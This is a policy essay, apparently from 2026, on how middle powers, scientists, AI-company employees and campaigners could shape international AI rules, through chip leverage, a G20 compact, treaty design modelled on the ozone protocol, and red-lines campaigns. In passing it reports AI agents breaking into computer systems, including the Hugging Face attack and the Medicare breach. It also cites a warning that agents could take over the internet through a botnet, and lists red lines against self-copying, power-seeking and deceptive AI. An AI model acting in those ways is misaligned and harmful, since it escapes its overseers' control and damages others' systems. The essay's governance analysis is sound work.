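The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN Scientific Panel counted. If all other countries pooled their computing power, they would have two-thirds as much as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. Middle powers (other states with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to influence international rules) therefore cannot bargain by threatening to build frontier AI themselves. They need to control something else that the United States, China or AI companies want.

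### What they have to bargain with

The easiest leverage for a coalition of states to use is access to its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code on how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Most large developers evidently thought the European market was worth the administrative work. This pressure has less effect on what they train in their home countries.

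Chip production gives fewer countries stronger leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) calls these machines as vital to the AI boom as Nvidia's chips. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, which has held back Chinese chipmakers. However, it did so at American urging, and the machines contain American parts, so Washington has leverage over ASML too. Refusing to sell new machines would also take years to have much effect, because factories could keep using the ones they have.

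Other countries are trying to invest their way into the supply chain. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, according to Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026). The UK government promised a national plan for AI hardware in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Such plans may be profitable, but a country with 8 per cent of the market for a service that others also offer can't put pressure on anyone by threatening to withdraw it.

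Britain's best asset is expertise. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the institute needs access to models to test them. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The National says this was the first time Anthropic had done so.

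Energy and land give states less leverage than they appear to. Before a company builds a data centre, it can choose between many countries with cheap power, and they compete to attract it. Once the data centre is built, the company can't move it, so the host could demand inspections, but only if it is willing to deter future investors. The host may also need US permission to import the chips. Canada's critical minerals give it limited leverage for a similar reason, since a buyer with enough time can usually find another mine.

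Votes and legitimacy put little direct pressure on the great powers. Middle powers and small states can outvote the United States in the General Assembly, as they did over the Scientific Panel, but the Assembly cannot force it to do anything. Legitimacy matters when a powerful government or company wants others to accept its decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Sam Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Advocates can quote that back to him, though he gave up nothing by saying it.

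Middle powers can impose a meaningful penalty only through the market and the chip supply chain. The other channels are mainly useful for turning an agreed demand into a rule that other countries will accept.

### Resolutions, friends and chairs

A government can start by proposing a UN resolution and recruiting co-sponsors. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea did this with the first General Assembly resolution on military AI. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and only North Korea and Russia voted against it. Because both sponsors had already hosted summits on the subject, many delegations knew the arguments before they saw a draft.

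The president of the UN General Assembly chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and they produced the successive drafts. Other states had to respond to their text, which gave them a lot of influence for a country the size of Costa Rica. But they needed a text that all states could accept, so they had to weaken or narrow it where others insisted.

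A group of friends is an informal circle of delegations that meets between sessions to share information and prepare common positions. China and Zambia launched one on AI capacity building in December 2024. Co-chairing the group lets Zambia join discussions early, with few resources, on a subject it cares about. The risk is that the larger partner does most of the drafting while the smaller one mainly adds its endorsement.

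Chairing can give a very small state influence. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, will co-chair the next Global Dialogue with South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two ambassadors' work to reach common understandings will shape the themes and consultations and set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes. But a chair has to look neutral, so a government with a controversial proposal may do better to let another state chair.

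### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain has the most ambitious plan for using a forum's presidency. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the General Assembly in September that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted members to agree on a single set of global principles and standards, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

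On 30 November he gave members of parliament more detail. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

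Leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help, a good way to win support from governments that could not test a model without it.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports his argument that small working groups agreed on principles, which each country then put into practice itself. The comparison leaves out the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 also set up in 2009, with a permanent staff, to review whether members carry out the reforms. Britain could copy the working groups much more easily than the board, because *The US will ask the G20 not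 to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The 2008 crisis had also hit the American economy first, so the United States did not need to be persuaded that something had gone wrong.

enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a two-stage British plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. It would then seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing".

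Governments that want to influence the compact, such as Kenya's or Brazil's, have until about March 2027. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that sherpas usually settle the framework of what leaders will try to agree at their first meeting, in December or January, and at another in March. Officials expected no separate session on AI at the December summit in Miami. Burnham himself says that November would be too late to put safeguards in place.

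The four principles also lack detail. "Independent experts can check", for example, could mean anything from reading a company's report to running tests on an unreleased model. Burnham and his staff worked out the principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to enikos.gr. An MP from his own party complained that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, said fully developed standards would take years. This criticism is harsh for a plan that was a few days old, and a short list is easier to negotiate than a long one.

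Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says it will seek international agreement first. That looks like the wrong order for incident reporting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that ministers are already considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents. If Britain passed one in early 2027, other governments could copy a working rule, and Britain would still have that rule if the G20 failed to agree.

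### Paying for the work and starting small

Governments can also buy some influence by paying for staff and research. Even small sums make a large difference to the Global Dialogue, which depends on donations. Norway paid for the brief in which Camelli and de Mooij proposed their Roadmap, six months before the Geneva session, and Germany, Japan and Spain helped to fund the Scientific Panel. Donors can keep an office open or help an idea circulate, but others may suspect them of paying for particular conclusions.

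Another option is to start with a few willing governments and let others join later, as in the landmine process. Norway and Finland took this approach with their declaration on human control of AI. Chatham House points out that the signatories were all arguably middle powers and included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as democracies such as Canada, but not Britain. The signatories could now add a modest duty, such as warning each other about serious incidents, without waiting for the United States.

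Canada may want to lead such a coalition. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an alliance of middle powers at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes a policy of building domestic capacity, passing targeted laws and forming coalitions on particular issues. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that a group of Canadian experts wanted Canada and the EU to go further and outline a Middle Power Charter. Tapscott argues that AI governance should be central to the charter.

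### Proposals for a middle-power agreement

Several proposals would use the coalition to stop or slow the development of superintelligence. The most forceful, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, first considers a country that allies itself with a superpower. That country has to trust its ally to avoid a catastrophe, with little or no control over whether it does, and then to respect its sovereignty after gaining a lead that nobody can challenge. The paper concludes that most middle powers would be safer if they acted together to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

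Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft agreement. They would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, and would escalate to sanctions and then full economic isolation as a non-member's research became more dangerous. In an extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on these steps in advance and take them together, so that a superpower could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

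The MIRI team has argued separately that an agreement could work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This addresses the fear that a country outside the agreement would race ahead, but it doesn't show that middle powers could make an agreement work without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expected those two to lead, but left room on the governing council for states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands or South Korea could realistically aim for a seat there.

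Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* recommends nearly the opposite. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence first, which could leave the United States with almost the whole world economy. It therefore advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the Americans beat China, and to bargain for a good deal in return while their help is still needed.

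| Proposal | Who would join | What they would threaten or offer | How it would involve the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | Middle powers, as many as possible | Trade limits, then sanctions, and force in an extreme case | Make it too costly to stay outside |
| MIRI | States that control chips, factories and cloud access | No advanced chips or cloud access for outsiders | Both would lead from the start |
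| Forethought | American allies with influence over AI | Help against China in exchange for guarantees | Rely on the United States needing allies; China stays out |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Shared standards and expert help | Both are members and would have to agree |

The first plan would require countries such as Japan to impose sanctions on the United States, which defends them. A cabinet seems unlikely to agree to that unless it already thought superintelligence was likely to kill its citizens. Forethought's plan is easier to start but could speed up the race. Once the United States had the decisive lead that Forethought expects, its allies could no longer make it keep its promises, so they would need to receive most of what they were promised before then.

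For now, the most useful idea in these proposals is to agree on penalties in advance. A smaller coalition could use this approach to enforce a modest duty, such as reporting break-ins. If a developer hid a break-in from one member, every member would suspend government contracts with that developer on the same day.

### How the ozone treaty rewarded joining

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a similar worry, that countries outside the agreement would take business from those inside it. Every UN member has since joined, and three parts of the protocol's design helped bring them in.

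The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. A government could therefore ratify early without having to cut production while most of its competitors did not. The protocol took effect in January 1989.

The second made staying out costly. From 1990 members stopped importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them. Later they restricted products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the same limits. South Korea, which exported large numbers of appliances and cars, joined in 1992.

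Money and extra time brought poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Developing countries that consumed little of these substances could delay their cuts by ten years. The fund that helped bring in China and India had $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if those two joined. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund.

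#### Which parts would work for AI?

A clause that delays duties is easy to copy, but its effect depends on the measure it uses. An AI treaty could, for example, take effect once its members held a certain share of the world's largest AI supercomputers. On the UN panel's figures, all countries except the United States together have about 25 per cent, and all except China have about 85 per cent. Any threshold above 25 per cent would therefore give the United States a veto, and any threshold above 85 per cent would give China one too. A two-thirds threshold like Montreal's would give only the United States a veto.

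An AI treaty could require both the United States and China to join before it takes effect. That might be acceptable for a limit on large training runs, but it would be a mistake for incident reporting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect in thirty years because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Negotiators could avoid this by having less demanding duties, such as incident reporting, start after, say, ten ratifications, and more demanding ones, such as training limits, start only once both powers had joined.

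The ozone fund's model would also work well for AI. For example, Guterres's proposed AI fund could give a share in a regional testing centre to any country that passed an incident-reporting law and registered its large data centres.

The ozone treaty's trade limits are the hardest part to copy. They worked because the United States and the European Community, the largest producers of the chemicals, were inside the treaty and the countries under pressure were mostly smaller. A coalition of middle powers would be pressuring the two largest AI producers from outside. Customs officers can also stop a container of chemicals more easily than they can stop a company from using a foreign model over the internet.

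Trade limits could still stop frontier development from spreading. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan refused to supply chips and equipment to any new host country that would not allow inspections, a developer would find it much harder to escape regulation by moving. The United States and China might even support this, since neither wants another rival.

### The objections

Critics doubt that middle powers can pressure companies whose models they use every day. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June showed how little say foreign customers have. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) finds that middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity.

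Middle powers can reduce the threat without closing the gap with the US and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they need enough capacity and choice of supplier to "prevent dependence from becoming subordination", and that their best opportunity is in AI for industry, since many of them are strong in manufacturing. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes a related case for national strategies. A hospital that can switch to another model within a week is much harder to threaten, even if the other model is worse. But few governments have tested whether their hospitals could switch that quickly, and a coalition should do so before making any threats.

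Retaliation is the more serious objection, because it has worked recently. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That autumn the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers ran short, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

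Canada and the Netherlands each acted mostly alone. When Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark in 2026, European leaders stood together and prepared trade measures, and he settled for a security pact, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. He also settled because financial markets had reacted badly. European voters would put up with a lot over territory such as Greenland, but they may not accept higher prices for a rule about AI audits.

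A great power would also try to split the coalition by offering one member a private deal. Penalties for leaving would discourage members from accepting, but they would also discourage countries from joining. A common fund to compensate members that suffer retaliation seems better, although no such fund exists for AI.

The third objection is that middle powers want different things. Hindustan Times calls the response to Carney's appeal patchy and says that Brazil, India and South Africa are unsure why Canada should lead. Some governments want safety rules first, while others want chips. The membership is also unclear because there is no agreed definition of a middle power.

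A coalition on one issue can work despite this. In September 2026 a dozen states, including Britain, Canada and France, backed common measures against trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The National offers this as a model, and it shows that a few governments can act without waiting for everyone, though none of them was opposing a country that supplies its software. On AI, countries as different as Australia and the United Arab Emirates have so far agreed only on a sentence about human control. A duty to report incidents is probably the most they would accept today, since it asks little of them and any of them could be the next to find an AI agent in its servers.

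They might accept more after a disaster. Chatham House thinks coordination is nearly impossible now and urges states to prepare for an AI crisis that could change this. Burnham's change of mind is some evidence that a crisis could do so. A cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline in late November, and a source told Politico that this convinced him the matter was serious. If a larger attack has the same effect on other leaders, they will have only days to agree on a response, and a coalition with a finished text would have a much better chance of getting it adopted.

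## Campaigns by scientists, companies and civil society

Scientists, company employees and campaigners are trying to write the text on AI that a coalition wants to have ready before the next crisis, and to persuade ministers to support it. Political scientists offer three explanations of how similar groups changed the rules on whaling, the ozone layer and landmines.

### How outsiders change international rules

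In the introduction to a journal issue on networks of experts, which he calls epistemic communities, Haas (1992) argues that governments turn to them when a problem is hard to understand and its outcome depends on what other governments do. Officials then use the experts' description of the problem to work out their country's interests. Members of these networks share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Some take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. But Haas accepts that power still limits how far states follow experts. One study in the same issue found that expert agreement shaped the postwar economic settlement only in areas removed from political conflict.

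On this account, an AI campaign should get American and Chinese scientists to agree on what can go wrong and how to detect it, then help people who share that understanding get positions in ministries and testing institutes. Mass petitions would matter much less.

Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* covers activists who work across borders, from the anti-slavery movement to human rights groups in Latin America. In their "boomerang" theory, as summarised in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, campaigners whose own government blocks them take their case to organisations abroad, which get foreign governments or international bodies to put pressure on it. By this logic, Americans who get nowhere with the White House should take their evidence to Canberra, Ottawa or Brussels. This works only if the foreign government has something Washington wants, and a Chinese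 campaigner who tried it could be imprisoned.

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads from its first promoters to general acceptance. At first, a few committed people persuade governments one by one, often through an organisation such as the UN. Once roughly a third of all states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point, and other governments join to avoid being left out, even without demand at home. Some states matter more than others because the norm would fail without them. The landmine ban fits this pattern well. About 60 governments supported it by May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December. An AI campaign should therefore choose a simple demand and sign up governments quickly, starting with those that others copy.

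### The call for red lines

Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI developer or user may do, and to enforce the agreement. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. Over 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

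Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign behind *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In it they give examples of red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but they endorse no particular list and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. This helped them recruit a wide range of signatories, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as a company. The drawback is that the signatories have not agreed on where any of the lines should be.

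The organisers published the route they hoped governments would take, so it is easy to compare with events.

| What the organisers hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit, February 2026 | A declaration of voluntary principles |
| The UN Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | Its first brief covered the attack on Hugging Face |
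| The Global Dialogue sets out red lines in its outcome document, July 2026 | The co-chairs listed four general areas of convergence |
| By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or willing states launch them | In September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution |

The September declaration, which Finland and Norway started, comes closest to what the campaign wanted. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the proposed institution could write common standards, help to check compliance and convene governments once an AI system passed an agreed level of capability. That threshold is close to a red line because crossing it would trigger a response. But nothing public shows that the campaign caused the declaration. The leaders pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting into real computers,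 and these might have led to a similar text without the campaign.

The declaration is also far from Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of UN members, or about 64 states. The 22 leaders represent 21 states and the European Commission, but not the United States or China.

The organisers say they have worked with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. The same six dangers came up each time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children. This is encouraging, but agreeing on which models to ban is much harder than agreeing on the dangers. As a sign of momentum since the launch, the organisers also list JD Vance and Pope Francis among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. However, Francis died five months before the campaign began, and Vance is better known for warning in Paris against too much regulation.

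### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closest to what Haas describes. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang brought together a small group of experts in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In Beijing the following March, the group proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and asked developers to show that their systems were safe.

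The scientists address governments and developers in general, not one forum. Their clearest effect has been on other campaigns. The organisers of the red lines call cite the Beijing statement as a precedent for their example on self-copying, and all four conveners of the dialogues signed the call. Effects on government decisions are harder to trace. The dialogues could still help the new US–China incident channel, which needs people on both sides who already agree on what a dangerous failure looks like.

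IDAIS participants do not speak for their whole field. The organisers invited people who were already worried, and other experts, including some on the UN Scientific Panel, think talk of catastrophe is unhelpful. In Haas's account, experts gain influence partly by agreeing on causes, but AI researchers as a group do not agree on them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI research that AI systems do themselves. The list of signatories that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer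 Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they accept no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI's endorsement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which the company could sign without changing anything it was doing.

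The employees appealed directly to their own government rather than through a foreign ally. This was reasonable because the US government has more influence over these companies than any other government does, but it also meant that one refusal could stop the plan.

#### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

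His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

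The essay influenced companies more than governments. Altman promised to match the first step within days, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance.

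In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, had advocated similar steps. He also proposed principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although a pause was the highest of the four levels he had set out in September.

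### Company expertise and self-interest

AI companies are worth listening to because they see failures first. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach both involved OpenAI's agents, and outsiders relied heavily on the company's records to learn what had happened. The warnings also began before the companies started preparing to sell shares. TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

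In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race while it prepares a stock market listing. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, for example, a start-up may not be able to afford an audit that a large company hardly notices. A limit on the speed of AI development could preserve the current order of the leading companies, and an exemption from competition law could let them divide a market as well as agree on safety.

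Foreign competition complicates the motives further. Amodei wants tighter chip controls on China and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. These policies could keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales. The New Indian Express observes that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks why anyone should assume that the country will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to decide everything else.

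Governments can sort these proposals by whom they would burden. Incident reports and embedded evaluators expose a company's mistakes and secrets, so a company that asks for them gives some evidence that the risk is real. Export controls, action against distillation and exemptions from competition law mainly burden rivals or customers, so governments should want independent evidence for those. Governments can also adopt an idea but change the company's design. For example, a regulator could choose the evaluators and have them report to it.

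### Drafting, briefing and training

Much advocacy at the UN takes place in small meetings. A researcher explains a subject to a diplomat who also covers fisheries and human rights, then offers a sentence for her to propose and a weaker version to accept if others object. Early proposals have an advantage because opponents have to argue for removing a sentence that is already in the first full draft, while a late proposal needs a delegation willing to reopen the text. Advocates who wanted to influence resolution 79/325 had their best chance before the first full draft appeared in March 2025.

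Climate negotiations show how outside drafters can influence a treaty. In the early 1990s, lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London charity, advised a group of small island states. In 1994 the islands proposed a protocol requiring rich countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Three years later, the Kyoto Protocol set average cuts of about 5 per cent. The islands had helped to make binding targets the subject of the talks, but they could not get larger countries to accept a 20 per cent cut.

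The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, trains diplomats on AI. Communications of the ACM describes AI Safety Connect, held alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2025, where scientists, policymakers and campaigners discussed AI agents and red lines. Such contacts help small diplomatic missions most, but those missions are also least able to tell when an adviser is presenting a disputed view as settled, so advisers should say who pays them and where other experts disagree.

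### What a submission to Geneva could change

The consultations before the first Global Dialogue illustrate how advocates can use formal submissions, the cheapest way to take part. For example, a charity in Nairobi that wanted governments to report serious AI incidents to each other could mark safety as an urgent theme, name existing projects and suggest how to organise the meeting. The co-chairs could then use its ideas when planning the sessions and writing their summary.

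The charity could not add military AI to the agenda, extend the meeting beyond two days or give the Dialogue power to decide anything, because the General Assembly had already settled those points. Hundreds of submissions included a request for the process to continue, but the co-chairs could only pass it on. The areas of convergence listed in the summary did not include a duty to report incidents.

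Child protection did better, and the Center on International Cooperation says it stood out among the summary's recurring themes. But the UN Secretary-General and many governments also pressed for it, so it is impossible to say how much the submissions contributed. Aneja and Gupta, writing for the Global Network Initiative, praise the organisers for asking contributors what value the Dialogue could add, but say it is unclear how much anyone will use the answers.

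A charity with little time would probably do best to send a short proposal and spend the rest of its effort persuading a government to repeat it during the discussions. Another possible route for 2027 is a "Citizens' Track", which participants discussed at the 8 July meeting in Geneva summarised by the Global Network Initiative. Hundreds of community assemblies would feed their conclusions into the Dialogue and the Geneva AI Summit, but the organisers still need governments to agree to listen.

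### Public opinion

Surveys suggest that most people favour international rules for AI, at least in principle. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and around three-quarters supported international laws. Respondents could also support national rules, so the survey does not show that people prefer UN regulation to regulation by their own government.

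Other surveys tested stronger language. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities showed about 2,400 American adults the statement that the company heads had just signed, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Roughly six in ten agreed and about a quarter disagreed. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

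It is easy to agree with a statement about preventing extinction, and none of these questions asked people to accept slower medical research, more expensive software or a Chinese lead in return. All three surveys also came before the break-ins of summer 2026. The results can help a minister show that voters would probably not punish her for supporting a treaty, but not that they would punish her for opposing one.

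### Alarm or development

Advocates disagree about whether to lead with AI's dangers or its benefits for poorer countries. Warnings attract attention quickly, and recent incidents have made them more credible. But a warning about extinction can sound remote to a health minister whose hospitals lack reliable electricity, and advocates lose credibility when their predictions don't come true on time.

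A development message suits the Global Dialogue's mandate and the priorities of most UN members. Companies can also accept it easily, because it can mean more sales of their products. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that its spread, especially in the global South, needed to speed up.

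Campaigners can argue for incident reporting differently in Nairobi and Washington, as long as they ask for the same reporting duty in both. A country that is putting its clinics online has as much reason as Australia to want a warning when an AI agent breaks into computer systems.

### A ban or a process

A ban is a clear demand, and the public can see whether governments have adopted it, but an agreement to hold talks is easier to win because governments can join it even if they disagree about the result. At the November talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners wanted a treaty and got two more years of work. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the Swiss chair called this a "concrete result", while critics including Human Rights Watch said it was "pushing the can down the road".

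Campaigners also disagree about what to ban. The scientists' red lines mostly concern what a model can do, such as copying itself. Human rights groups at the 8 July meeting wanted to start from human rights law and ban uses that violate it, including some forms of mass surveillance. They did not want to wait for scientific consensus, because the harm was already documented. A single list could include both kinds of ban, but a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may agree only to the scientists' bans.

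Demands for a process can also weaken within a day. In his speech in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The joint call he presented at the close was only for states to "begin discussions". Campaigners who settle for a process should at least insist on a deadline and a named product, such as a draft text, so that they can show when governments fail to deliver.

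### When a forum replaces action

Some campaigners fear that new forums let governments look active without doing much. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva, and that the UN should separate questions that need more debate from those that need rules. In nine weeks that autumn, leaders, companies and the UN produced the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, the White House accord, a "Paris Call" and the call from Barbados, none of which is legally binding.

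Critics who say a forum has replaced action would need to show that a government dropped or delayed a rule because talks were under way. Britain comes close, since it is seeking international agreement before it passes an AI law. Elsewhere, the likely alternative to a weak forum is often no action. The Trump administration, for example, would very likely not have regulated AI more strictly without the Global Dialogue.

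In the Paris Call, which Macron launched on 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies promised to share known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they could sell in a country's market. If even a few large European countries adopted that condition, a company would lose customers by breaking its promise.
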